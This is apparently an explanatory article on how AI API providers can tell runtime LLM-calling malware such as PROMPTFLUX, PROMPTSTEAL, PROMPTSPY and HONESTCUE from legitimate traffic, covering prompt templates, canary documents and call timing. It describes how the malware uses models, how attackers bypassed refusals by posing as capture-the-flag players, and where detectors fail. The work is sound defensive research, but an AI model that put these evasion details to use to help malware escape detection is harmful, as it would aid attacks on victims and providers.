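# How AI providers can tell malware's API traffic from legitimate applications

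## What is malware that calls a language model, and what does the provider see?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, including computer code, in response to text. The companies that run the best-known models, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell developers access to them through an application programming interface (API). A developer's program sends a request over the internet, the company's servers run the model, and the answer comes back within seconds. Shopping assistants, translation tools and coding software work this way. Since 2025, some malware, which is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, has also used LLMs through an API.

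Runtime LLM malware is malware that queries a language model while it runs on a victim's machine. Unless the attacker has set up a private model, every query goes to a provider, the company that runs the model and answers the API calls, whether it built the model or only hosts it. The provider can stop whatever part of the attack depends on the model, on every infected machine that uses the same account, by no longer answering the calls. It doesn't have to find the malicious program among the files on each computer, as an antivirus product does. But it first has to distinguish the malicious calls from those of ordinary applications, without seeing the program that made them.

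### Malware that AI wrote, and malware that runs on AI

Much of what is called AI malware never calls a language model. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study by the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples with some link to AI, including the FunkSec ransomware family. Several research teams think FunkSec's author wrote part of it with a model's help, and Unit 42 found seven versions from six days in January 2025, a pace that also suggests such help. But the finished ransomware runs without a model. A provider's model may have answered the author's questions weeks earlier, but the provider sees no traffic when the program starts encrypting a victim's disk. Other samples have even less to do with AI, such as some cryptocurrency miners whose only link to it is "ChatGPT" in their filename.

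FRUITSHELL is a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, lists it in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) among five malware families with new AI features, because its code contains prompts (instructions to a language model). The prompts are meant to mislead the language models that defenders use to analyse suspicious files. The report doesn't describe FRUITSHELL itself querying a model, so it too falls outside the definition.

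Whose machine makes the call also matters. In November 2026 Google reported on a server where attackers ran exploit_agent, a set of cooperating AI agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the system compares web applications before and after a security patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes an attack and launches it. A configuration file on the server held API keys for language models, so providers presumably received the system's requests. Unlike the key inside runtime malware, which travels with every copy of the program, these keys stayed on the attackers' own server.

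### What the model does for the malware

Conventional malware carries its instructions inside it, where a scanner can compare them with known samples. Malware that calls a language model can instead get instructions from the model while it runs. PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group classed as experimental, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code so that the next copy looks unfamiliar to scanners. PROMPTSTEAL gets Windows commands from a model and runs them without checking them. The Russian state group APT28 used it against Ukraine in 2025, the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation. HONESTCUE, which Google described as an experiment in February 2026, requests code from a model that downloads and starts a second piece of malware.

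The Android backdoor PROMPTSPY uses a language model to choose its next action on the phone's screen. According to the security vendor Secure Blink, the malware sends the model a description of the visible buttons and fields and receives a click or swipe to perform. In May 2026, Google treated PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift toward attacks steered by a model. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that Google disabled the assets linked to the malware and found no app containing it on Google Play. Those findings don't establish how many phones it reached, if any.

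QUIETVAULT, also seen in operations, does not use an attacker's API key. It steals developers' access tokens for the code-sharing services GitHub and NPM, then uses AI command-line tools already installed on the machine to search for more secrets. Such a tool normally runs under the login of the person who installed it, so the provider would receive a request from a real customer's account, sent through genuine client software on that customer's usual computer.

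An attacker can also use the API only to communicate with malware. SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft found in a real intrusion in 2025, used an OpenAI API for command and control (C2), the channel through which malware receives instructions and returns results. The attacker left encrypted commands in the service's storage, and the infected machine collected them. SesameOp doesn't use a model, so it is not strictly runtime LLM malware, but its calls reach the same servers and the provider has the same reasons to find them.

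### One call, from the infected machine and back

Suppose malware on an office laptop needs a command. It builds a request from the model name, prompt and API key that its author prepared. The API key is a secret string that identifies the account to the provider. The attacker may have opened that account or may be using someone else's. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks PROMPTSTEAL probably uses stolen keys. The prompt can be the same on every victim's machine, or it can include material from the laptop, such as a list of running programs.

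The laptop then opens an encrypted connection to the provider's public address, the same one legitimate customers use, and sends the request as an HTTP POST, the type of message a browser uses to submit a web form. A few short lines called headers come before the text and contain the key and usually a name for the client software. Because the connection is encrypted, someone monitoring the office network can tell only that the laptop connected to an AI service and roughly how much data it sent.

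The provider's servers decrypt the request, check the key, look up the account, confirm that it is within its limits and pass the prompt to the model. The provider can also run classifiers, programs that score a prompt or an answer for signs of misuse. Google strengthened its classifiers after studying PROMPTFLUX. The model produces its answer in tokens, the word fragments used as the unit of billing, and the provider counts the tokens in both the prompt and the answer.

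The model's answer returns over the same connection. The prompts in both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL ask for only code or commands, because a polite opening sentence would break a program that runs the text exactly as it arrives. The program on the laptop runs the answer or saves it for later, and the provider doesn't see what happens to it. If the malware calls again in an hour, many APIs treat the request as new, and only the key, the address and any similarity in the text connect it to the earlier call.

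### What reaches the provider and what stays on the machine

A provider can sort its evidence into three kinds by source. Content signals come from the text of a request or of the model's answer. Traffic signals come from the number, timing and repetition of requests, which a provider can measure without reading the text. Identity signals come from the account, API key, payment details, client software or network address behind a request.

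| What reaches the provider | What it can reveal | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| API key and account | Which customer pays, how and since when | Identity |
| Network address | The machine or intermediary that made the connection, and its rough location | Identity |
| Headers and encryption settings | Traits of the software that made the call (its client fingerprint) | Identity |
| Time of each request | Rhythm, bursts, gaps, repetition | Traffic |
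| Token counts | The length of prompt and answer | Traffic |
| Model name | Which model the caller chose, and whether the choice ever changes | Traffic |
| Prompt | The task, and any data from the machine | Content |
| Answer | What the model supplied, or that it refused | Content |

The table does not include the program itself. A header may name a popular software library, but the caller can write anything in that header. The address is also only indirect evidence, because it may belong to the laptop, to the router of a whole office, or to an API relay, a service that pools many keys or accounts behind one address and forwards other people's requests.

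The provider also does not learn who owns the machine or what happens there after the answer arrives. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, poses as an image generator and asks the user a series of questions about the picture while it fetches commands in the background. Anyone who could see both the screen and the requests would recognize the deception, but the provider sees only the requests. A request for commands that list a computer's hardware, processes and network settings could equally come from an IT department's inventory tool. Unlike the inventory tool, PROMPTSTEAL runs without the owner's consent, which makes it malware, but no field in the request records whether the owner consented.

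Google's researchers had the same difficulty with prompts typed by hand. One group linked to China got past Gemini's refusals by posing as contestants in a capture-the-flag competition, a hacking game used for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that the same prompts would have been harmless from a real contestant.

A provider can make up for some of this by using information from beyond the single call. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a method that gives each actor it studies for misuse a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The company judges these factors using activity across its chat service, coding tool and API, as well as its safety classifiers and threat intelligence from public and internal sources.

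### How common such malware is

Google's reports from the autumn of 2026 describe AI use as routine among attackers, which is a much broader claim than one about malware that calls a language model at runtime. When the September report came out, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that defenders can now assume every threat actor uses AI in some capacity (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). That includes both phishing emails polished by a chatbot and programs that query Gemini from an infected laptop. A passage of the report quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes attackers moving from single prompts to using AI in several stages of an attack.

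Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, opens by describing the same shift toward frameworks in which several agents work together. Its most striking case is exploit_agent. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in the group, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first time the team had identified an attacker using models to automate the whole process, from finding a flaw to breaking in through it. Markovic also lists openly available agent tools, made for authorised security testing, that attackers have used against real victims; the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, on 13 November. The most noticeable growth here is in agents that attackers direct against their victims, and an attacker can run such an agent without leaving a model-calling program on anyone else's computer. A provider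 searching for criminal use of its API may well find more of these agents than runtime malware.

Only a few named malware families have been documented calling a language model at runtime so far, and many of them are prototypes. Four of the five families in Google's 2025 list query a model. Two of these, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, had been used in operations, while PROMPTFLUX and the ransomware PromptLock were experimental. HONESTCUE, a later family, is also experimental.

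Unit 42 found 12 of its 405 samples, or 3 percent, on customers' computers. The rest existed only in malware repositories and in sandboxes, the isolated machines on which analysts run suspicious programs. Many were demonstrations by researchers. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody can recover the money, and some samples attacked only the machine they ran on. Companies testing their own defences had submitted others.

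The telemetry comes from the computers of one vendor's customers and ends in June 2025, the month in which Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, so the count offers little evidence about later malware. The 405 samples also include malware whose only connection to AI is its branding. The make-up of the 12 matters more here than their number. They belong to five families, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the five as querying a model while it runs. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it executes. This fits FunkSec well, but it can hardly apply to a program that gets its commands from a model during the attack.

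Prototypes make detection harder for a provider even when they harm nobody, because some of the traffic that looks most like an attack may come from people who study attacks. If an analyst runs a sample in a sandbox with an internet connection, and the sample's API key still works, the provider receives a real call from the malware even though there is no victim.

### When a signal separates

To separate malicious from legitimate traffic, a trait must be much more common in malicious traffic, not just typical of it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 malicious keys send requests for bare code, but so do 45 of every 100 legitimate keys, because ordinary software also has to process the model's output. Such requests are weak evidence of malware because they are only twice as common among malicious keys. Now suppose that a rarer trait appears in 30 of every 100 malicious keys and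 1 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. Checking for it would miss most of the malware, but the trait is 300 times as common among malicious keys, so a key that shows it deserves a close look.

These comparisons use the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a signal appears in malicious traffic than in legitimate traffic. The *base rate* is the share of all keys or accounts that are malicious. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate keys or accounts that a detector wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged keys or accounts that are malicious. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Google's list of families and Unit 42's count of samples don't give a base rate, because neither shows what share of a provider's keys are malicious. If that share is very small, even a detector that rarely errs will flag more legitimate keys than malicious ones.

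## What do the requests themselves give away?

The text of a request is the obvious place to look for a trait that is common in malware and rare in other software. Some malware is easy to recognize from its prompts. Other malware needs so little from the model, or has such blandly worded prompts, that a careful human reader would see nothing wrong. Four families cover most of this range, from PROMPTFLUX, whose prompts make their purpose explicit, to HONESTCUE, whose prompts could come from a programming course.

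### PROMPTFLUX: the malware is in the request

PROMPTFLUX is malware written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, that runs a decoy installer to hide what it is doing. Its "Thinking Robot" module requests VBScript code from Gemini that evades antivirus software. In the samples Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, the malware logged Gemini's answers, but its author had disabled the function for updating the program with them. Another variant uses a prompt that gives the model the role of an expert in obfuscation (rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to recognise) and has it rewrite the entire program every hour. Each new version must contain the decoy, the API key and the rewriting routine so that the cycle can continue.

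A filter that looks for stated intent would catch the phrase about antivirus software. Even if the malware's author deleted that phrase, the malware would still expose itself because it has to pass everything on to the next version. Gemini can only rewrite a program it receives, so the provider gets a copy of the source code and can scan it the way an antivirus product scans a file. The source also contains the same API key that the request carries in its header. If the variant works as designed, the code that Gemini returns at ten o'clock comes back as input at eleven. Two copies on two computers may look unrelated to a scanner, but the old version and the new one have both passed through the provider's servers.

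Each of these features has a close parallel in legitimate software. Software companies obfuscate their products to prevent copying, and a commercial obfuscator built on a model would send source code with much the same instruction. A coding agent, a program that lets a model write and edit files over many steps, routinely sends back code the model wrote a minute earlier. Developers leave API keys in scripts they submit for debugging. But an obfuscator normally works on its customers' code, not its own, and it is hard to think of a legitimate program that would submit its own source code every hour, including its API key, and ask the model to make the code unrecognisable.

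Attackers who type their prompts by hand can give themselves away in the same way. The Iranian state group Temp.Zagros gave Gemini a script and asked for help with it. The script contained the address of the group's C2 server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

PROMPTFLUX is the easiest of the four families to recognise from the text of its requests, but it is weak evidence about malware in actual use, because Google judged that it could not yet compromise a device or a network.

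### PROMPTSTEAL: an administrator's request

Attackers have used PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported as LAMEHUG, against real targets. Its prompts are much less revealing. It queries Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, through the API of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models from many developers. In one prompt, it requests Windows commands that collect details of the computer's hardware, processes, services, network and company domain and write them to a text file. In the other, it requests commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's folders into a single folder. In both, it requests the commands on one line, without formatting.

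In *From Prompt to Payload*, the research team at Splunk, a maker of security monitoring software, reconstructed the attack by capturing the model's replies. The replies contain commands that use standard Windows tools such as systeminfo, whoami and xcopy. Splunk offers rules for detecting these commands on the victim's computer, but acknowledges that administrators often run one of them, a query about disk drives, for inventory and diagnostics.

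PROMPTSTEAL's first prompt, for a hardware inventory, could have come from an inventory tool. The second, for a command to copy documents, is a little stranger. Backup software copies documents too, but it has little reason to get the command from a language model, and even less to put the copies in the same folder as a hardware inventory. Both prompts name that folder, so a provider learns more from reading them together than from reading either alone.

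Splunk also found a variant that encodes its prompt in Base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. This hides the prompt from an analyst who searches the file for readable sentences. If the malware decodes the prompt before sending it, the provider still receives the original words.

### PROMPTSPY: a harmless persona

PROMPTSPY's prompt tells Gemini to act as an assistant that automates Android phones. According to ESET, the Slovak security company that discovered the malware, PROMPTSPY sends Gemini the text, type and position of everything on the screen in XML, a structured text format. Gemini must reply in JSON, another such format, with an action, its coordinates and a status of in progress, completed or impossible. The malware performs the action, then sends the new screen and a fixed sentence stating that the action was performed. This continues until Gemini confirms success.

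PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to lock the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps, so that neither the user nor the system closes it. A model is useful here because the steps differ between manufacturers. The malware also gives the attacker remote control of the phone, intercepts the PIN and covers the uninstall button with an invisible rectangle, all without Gemini. The provider therefore sees only the least harmful part of what the malware does.

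Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the persona is meant to get past the model's safety filters, but it is also a fair description of the task. Companies that test apps on many phones before release need software that reads a screen and chooses the next tap, and so do people who cannot operate a touchscreen. Either kind of tool might send the same XML and require the same JSON as the malware.

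The goal stated in the prompt includes the app's name, a variation on "MorganArg", which ESET connects to a fake Chase bank website aimed at Argentina. A provider that knew the name could search for it. But Google found that the malware adds the goal to the prompt in a separate routine, so its operators could change the goal without changing the persona and rules. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's phone and thinks it may be only a proof of concept.

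### HONESTCUE and the limits of reading one request

HONESTCUE's prompts request short programs in the C# programming language. One program only prints a greeting. Others download a file from a given address and run it, either from a temporary folder or directly in memory. The malware compiles the model's answer on the victim's machine with a standard Microsoft component, so the prompts specify a complete program whose class and method have the expected names.

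Google Threat Intelligence Group judged HONESTCUE's use of such a prompt "not malicious in its own right", and thought that anyone unaware of the malware would be unlikely to consider it malicious. This is plainly true of the greeting but a little generous to the other prompts. They name the class "Stage2", a security term for the second part of an attack, and few ordinary programs need to run a download without leaving a file behind. Even so, installers, updaters and plug-in systems all download code and run it, and a developer working with a coding agent could have a good reason to request every element of these programs.

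A filter that reads one request at a time, however capable, can't tell malware from a legitimate application when both send the same text. Suppose developers send a certain text 1,000 times a month and malware sends it 10 times. The filter can only block all 1,010 requests or none of them. Capture-the-flag prompts raise the same difficulty, since a student in a security course would write them too.

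*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) points out that malware can also be designed to split an attack across several prompts so that none looks overtly malicious. Filters that check one request at a time are still worth running, since they would stop a program like PROMPTFLUX. To detect HONESTCUE, a provider has to look at the form of the requests and how they relate to one another.

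### What remains when the prompt is innocent

Malware authors usually write their prompts in advance and put them in every copy of the program. ESET found that PROMPTSPY's code fixes both the AI model and the prompt. Every infected phone would therefore send almost identical instructions, with only the device model and screen contents changing. Nearly all software repeats its instructions this way. A shop's customer service bot, for example, sends the same page of instructions ahead of every customer's question. A repeated template therefore shows that a program is making the calls rather than a person typing questions, but most API callers are programs. The same template arriving from many accounts with no visible connection is more informative, because a company's private application normally runs on the company's own keys. The exception is open-source software, whose users each supply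 their own key.

Requests for bare code or structured output are an even weaker sign of malware, because coding agents, test tools and data-entry software all make them. Providers offer structured output as a standard feature, and PROMPTSPY gets it by turning on Gemini's JSON mode.

Malicious source code in a request doesn't show that malware sent it, because security tools submit such code too. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a system that searches PyPI, the public library of Python packages, for malware. It sends suspicious code to a language model with a fixed instruction that tells the model to act as a cybersecurity expert and return valid JSON. A single request therefore contains a repeated template, a persona, structured output and possibly real malware, so a detector that only counted these signals could mistake a protective tool for an attack. *MalGuard* has the model decide whether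 code is harmful, while PROMPTFLUX has it make harmful code harder to recognise. A provider can see that difference in the prompt, but a researcher who tests antivirus products may well ask for disguised code too.

PROMPTSTEAL requests commands from a model to inventory the infected computer, but it sends the results to the attacker's server, so the model never receives them. Unit 42 has described a dropper, a program that installs other malware, that has a model evaluate the infected system and decide whether the infection should go ahead. The provider presumably receives a description of the victim's machine in that exchange. IT support tools send similar descriptions when they diagnose a fault, and ordinary installers also check a computer before they continue. An inventory alone is therefore poor evidence of malware, and a provider would have to consider what decision the caller wants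 from the model.

A sequence of requests can reveal more than any single request. Raz and colleagues ran a complete attack in a sandbox using a ransomware prototype that ESET had found and named PromptLock. The prototype identified the machine, listed the files, selected valuable ones and had a model assess their contents for leverage. It then chose a form of attack, encrypted the files and wrote a ransom note. The attack took 17 calls to the model and about three minutes. Scripts that list files or encrypt a folder are unremarkable, and a security trainer might want a ransom note for an exercise. But there are few innocent explanations when requests for all of these come from one API key in that order.

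Coding agents resemble this more than any other common software does. They also explore a machine, read files, write scripts and send the error messages back when a script fails. The prototype did the same, and its first phase took one try in the undefended run and five in another. A rule that expected a fixed list of requests would have missed one of those runs, so a detector has to recognise the order of the requests' purposes and allow for repeats. Such a detector will also match authorised security tests, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission and go through much the same steps.

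Some malware, such as HONESTCUE, can get what it needs in one call, which leaves the provider no sequence of requests to examine. PROMPTSPY, by contrast, saves its earlier prompts and Gemini's answers to give the model context, so a provider may be able to read most of the exchange in the last request.

### How a provider finds a template

The simplest way to find repeated prompts is to compute a hash of each one, a short code derived from the text, and look for equal codes. This fails as soon as the texts differ by a single character, and PROMPTSPY's prompts differ with every phone model. Near-duplicate matching tolerates such changes. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity,

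J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of runs that both texts contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains. A prompt of 104 words has 100 five-word runs. If one word in the middle changes, five runs change with it. The two versions then share 95 runs out of 105 different ones, a similarity of about 0.90. Two unrelated prompts would score near zero.

Comparing every pair of requests would take a large provider far too long, but a technique called MinHash shortens the work. It applies a hash function to all the runs in a text and keeps only the smallest value. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. If the provider repeats this with, for example, 128 different hash functions, the share of values that match is a good estimate of that similarity. The provider can store the 128 values for each request and use them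 to look up likely matches.

Long variable inputs can still hide a template. Suppose each request contains a fixed instruction of 300 runs and a phone screen description of 2,700 runs that are different every time. Two such requests share only 300 of their 5,700 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.05. If the provider already knows the instruction, it can instead measure containment, the share of the template's runs that appear in the request. Containment here is 100 percent, however long the screen description is. If the provider doesn't know the instruction, it can limit the comparison to the openings of requests, where programs usually put their fixed text.

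An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program groups requests whose lists are close together, so it could connect two versions of a prompt even if the author had rephrased every sentence. It also brings in legitimate requests that mean nearly the same thing. An administrator's request for a hardware inventory would probably land in the same cluster as PROMPTSTEAL's first prompt, while word-for-word matching would keep them apart unless the administrator happened to use the same phrases. Clustering is therefore better for discovering a group of requests that deserves attention, and near-duplicate matching is better for deciding which requests belong to a particular program. An analyst who has read one of that program's requests can then apply the same judgement to the rest.

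HONESTCUE suits this approach. Google found many samples with small changes from one to the next, and concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the design. Small edits like these stop an exact hash from matching but leave most five-word runs intact.

Google has linked more than 100,000 prompts to a single campaign, although the campaign was a different kind of abuse from malware. The prompts tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently so that someone could train a rival model on it. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was in progress, but Google has not explained how. Google also observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. In both cases, Google had many prompts to compare.

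*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses the same kind of copying. Its detector tests whether the distribution of a window of queries differs from that of normal traffic. The window may mix queries from several users, which would matter for malware whose calls come from many victims. But copying a model takes a great many queries, while a single infected laptop may send two, so the method would need enough infected machines in the same window for their requests to stand out.

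A provider can also use prompts extracted from malware as templates and search its own traffic for matches. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes finding such prompts by searching a large collection of files for text structured like a prompt and having a small language model judge its intent. The search led to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware that uses a language model.

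Such a match identifies the prompt very reliably, but the sender may be an analyst running a sample rather than a victim's machine. Google and ESET have published prompts in their reports, so any reader can paste one into a chatbot. Unit 42 found that companies testing their own defences tend to upload the same file several times within a short period, often during office hours.

### Marking documents in advance

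Raz and colleagues at New York University propose that organisations plant canary files among their documents. These files look like normal reports or notes but contain a hidden identifier. If malware steals one and submits its text to a language model, the provider can recognise the identifier without interpreting the request.

The organisation makes the identifier by feeding a secret key and the file's name into a cryptographic function and keeping 128 bits of the result. It can hide these bits in an existing document by adding or substituting characters that are invisible or look like normal ones. It can also have GPT-2, a small, old language model, write a new document whose word choices encode the identifier. It can combine this second method with some of the character tricks.

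The provider runs a filter that extracts possible identifiers from incoming text and checks them against a registry before the model receives the text. In another version, the hidden data includes a digital signature, and the provider needs only the organisation's public key. Neither version requires access to the organisation's files or a list of its canary documents.

Raz and colleagues tested the methods on 100 documents each, after several kinds of processing:

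| What happened to the text before submission | Hidden characters only | Generated text plus hidden characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and reformatting | 100% recovered | 99% recovered |
| Standard clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The researchers ran their decoders 800 times on unmarked documents and got no verified match. They calculated that the probability of random data matching one of ten million registered identifiers is about 3 in 10³². No classifier that judges the meaning of a prompt can come close to a false-alarm rate this low.

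They also tried the system against the PromptLock ransomware prototype, which their own group had built. The file share held 288 files, including ten that looked sensitive, and two of those ten were candidates for canaries. A proxy server in front of a locally hosted model did the provider's checking. It detected the hidden-character canary after 63 seconds and the generated one after 113 seconds, each time when the ransomware submitted file contents for analysis. It then refused all further requests, and the ransomware encrypted nothing. They ran each method once, and the generated canaries had names chosen to attract an attacker, such as one suggesting a cryptocurrency wallet. The trial shows that the mechanism works from start to finish, but not how often malware would pick up a canary on a real company's network.

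The larger problem is that some AI-powered malware never sends the victim's documents to the model. Raz and colleagues argue that such malware cannot attack intelligently without sending stolen files to an external model. PROMPTSTEAL is a counterexample, because it gets the copy commands from the model but sends the documents straight to the attacker. PROMPTFLUX sends the model its own code, and HONESTCUE sends nothing from the victim's files. PROMPTSPY would trigger the filter only if a canary happened to be open on the screen. Canaries are much better suited to detecting PromptLock, and perhaps QUIETVAULT, which uses the victim's own AI tools to search files for secrets.

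The scheme is also a lot of work for providers, each of which has to run the filter on the text of every request and keep the registry or the public keys up to date. A provider that does not take part detects nothing. An organisation can run the filter on its own proxy instead, but it then checks only the traffic that passes through that proxy. Raz and colleagues do not specify how providers would receive the keys or whom they would notify.

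Checking for hidden characters adds less than a millisecond per request. Decoding the generated text adds 0.2 to 0.5 seconds because GPT-2 has to process it. Raz and colleagues suggest stopping at the first match to save time, but almost every request a provider receives will contain no canary, so there will be no match to stop at. A provider that wanted the 97 percent recovery rate would have to run the slow decoder on every request or find a way to choose which ones to decode.

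Even a verified match is not proof of malware. Employees often ask AI services to summarise their companies' documents or check the wording. Raz and colleagues cite the data security company Cyberhaven, which classified 34.8 percent of the data that workers submit to AI tools as sensitive. They think the canaries should catch such uploads, which makes sense for an organisation worried about leaks. But a provider looking for malware would see the same alarm for a careless employee as for a thief, and only the organisation's own records could show which of them had opened the file.

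## Does the timing of calls separate malware from scheduled software?

Even when prompts are as bland as HONESTCUE's, the provider has a record of when they arrived. Network defenders have long used timing to detect malware. Much conventional malware contacts its C2 server at regular intervals to check for instructions, which defenders call beaconing. These contacts show up in network logs even when encryption hides their content. On an office network, a beacon stands out because most other traffic comes from people. An AI provider has a harder task because most of its callers are programs, and many run on a schedule.

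### How network defenders find a beacon

*Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) describes a detector that works from flow records, which list who connected to whom, when, and how much data they exchanged. The detector measures the time between the starts of consecutive connections, then computes the average and standard deviation of these gaps. A low standard deviation, meaning the gaps are nearly equal, suggests a beacon.

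A spread of one minute is small for a program that calls every hour and large for one that calls every two minutes. Dividing the spread by the average gap makes the two comparable. The result is the coefficient of variation,

CV = s / m,

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps and m is their mean. A program that calls every 3,600 seconds with a spread of 60 seconds scores 60 / 3,600, or about 0.017. If calls arrive at random around a steady average rate, the standard deviation equals the mean and the score is about 1. People often score above 1, because they send several requests within minutes and then do something else for hours.

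Attackers can add a random delay to each call. Common attack frameworks have a setting for this, according to *MORTON* (2020), which presents a system for finding malware in DNS traffic (the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address). A moderate delay changes the score very little. If each hourly gap can be up to 20 percent longer or shorter, with every length equally likely, the score is still only about 0.12.

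A computer that sleeps at night distorts the score much more. Suppose malware on an office laptop calls every hour, and the laptop is on from nine to six. The malware makes ten calls a day, with nine gaps of one hour and one of 15 hours. The mean gap is 2.4 hours and the standard deviation is 4.2 hours, so the score is 1.75. By this measure the malware looks less regular than random arrivals, even though it called exactly on schedule whenever the laptop was on.

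Autocorrelation works better for the laptop that sleeps overnight. An analyst divides the log into slots of, say, ten minutes, marks the slots that contain a call, and compares the log with a copy of itself shifted by some interval. Shifting by one hour lines up nine of the laptop's ten daily calls with another call, while shifting by half an hour lines up none. The long overnight gap prevents only one match a day, so it doesn't dominate the result.

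Wide slots also absorb small delays, which is why *MORTON* groups lookups into time windows. *The Internet Pendulum* (2017), a study of repeating patterns in internet routes, instead allows for small differences when comparing routing updates. It counts two moments as a match if no more than 5 percent of its observation points disagree. The researchers tested the method on 14 address ranges that network operators alternately announce and withdraw every two hours for experiments. From one day of data, it correctly found a single four-hour cycle for each range.

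Slow beacons take longer to find. *MORTON*'s synthetic training data includes malware that calls every two to 12 hours. Malware that calls every 12 hours makes about 14 calls a week.

### Nightly reports and other regular callers

To use these methods on API logs, a provider can treat each combination of API key and network address as a network defender treats a machine and the server it contacts. PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrite would then be easy to find, but so would a shop's nightly sales report. If the report program starts at two every morning, give or take two minutes, it scores 120 / 86,400, or about 0.001, which makes it even more regular than the malware. A provider can therefore use regularity to tell machines from people, but not to tell malware from other software.

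Network defenders face a milder form of the same problem. *Characterising Dependency in Computer Networks using Spectral Coherence* (2017) reports a rhythm of around 57 seconds in a network's traffic. The researchers thought it might be beaconing, but they knew that earlier work had found the same rhythm in connections to the file-storage service Dropbox, and they note that most beaconing is benign. Software updates are another common false alarm, which *MORTON* filters out. Network defenders can set aside traffic to a software company's update server because they know the destination is harmless, but a provider can't filter by destination because every call in its log goes to the provider itself.

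*Whetstones* (2026) reports a much cleaner separation. The study computed the coefficient of variation for processes on a computer, some from adaptive malware and some from ordinary night-time activity. All 15 malware processes scored below the threshold of 1.5, and 14 of the 15 benign ones scored above it. For processes that make a program wait, the scores were 0.31 for malware and 9.79 for benign software. But the one false alarm came from scripted administration, and similar scripts make up a good part of a provider's normal traffic, so the false positive rate of 6.7 percent would be far higher among API customers with scheduled jobs. With only 15 benign processes, that rate is rough even for the computers in the study.

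*Whetstones* argues that adaptive malware must behave regularly, because scouting a network, checking for commands and keeping a foothold all require periodic action. That may hold for the malware's activity on the machine as a whole, but the provider sees only its calls to the model. HONESTCUE may need only one call, which would leave no interval between calls to measure. PROMPTSTEAL has only two prompts, and the PromptLock prototype finished within minutes. Among the families described so far, only PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant clearly calls often enough and for long enough for these statistics to be useful. SesameOp probably does too, because it has to check for new commands.

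### Five hundred machines on one key

Suppose 500 infected machines share one API key. Each is always on and calls every hour with a spread of 60 seconds. The provider receives 12,000 calls a day on that key, one every 7.2 seconds on average.

If the machines were infected at different times, their timers go off at different points in the hour. The gaps between successive calls on the whole key are then irregular, with a coefficient of variation close to 1. At the scale of seconds, the calls look almost random, like requests from visitors to a busy website. Splitting the calls by source address gives the provider 500 separate series, each with a coefficient of variation of about 0.017.

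If the machines instead all start together, for example because one malicious update infected them at the same moment, the key receives a burst of calls every hour until random delays spread the machines out. *DCP and VarDis* (2024) simulated drones exchanging radio messages, and senders whose intervals varied randomly by up to 10 percent either way had fallen out of step after about 50 messages. The delays in the malware example are smaller relative to the interval, and drift grows with the square root of the number of calls, so the same degree of scatter would take about 600 calls, or 25 days. Malware that calls on the hour by the computer's clock would never drift apart.

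The pooled log still contains some evidence of the hourly rhythm, because a provider that counted the key's calls per hour would find the total unusually steady. Nearly every machine calls exactly once in any given hour, so the total stays within about 3 of 500. If calls arrived at random at the same average rate, the total would typically vary by about 22.

*Analysis of Internet Measurement Systems for Optimized Anomaly Detection System Design* (2009) describes another way to find a periodic attack inside pooled traffic. The method measures the time between non-adjacent events and tests whether some intervals occur more often than they would by chance. In the example, about 17 calls from other machines fall by chance into the two-minute window centred one hour after any given call, and the same machine's next call falls into it roughly two times in three. That is an excess of only 4 percent,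 so the provider would need many thousands of calls to detect it. Splitting the traffic by address is much simpler, but it doesn't work when an API relay puts all the machines behind one address.

An inventory tool on 500 office servers would produce the same log, so none of this shows that the 500 machines are infected. Real infections would also call less regularly than in the example. Malware on office laptops can call only while the laptops are on, so its traffic would rise in the morning and fall in the evening, like that of an ordinary office application.

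### A rebuild set off by detection

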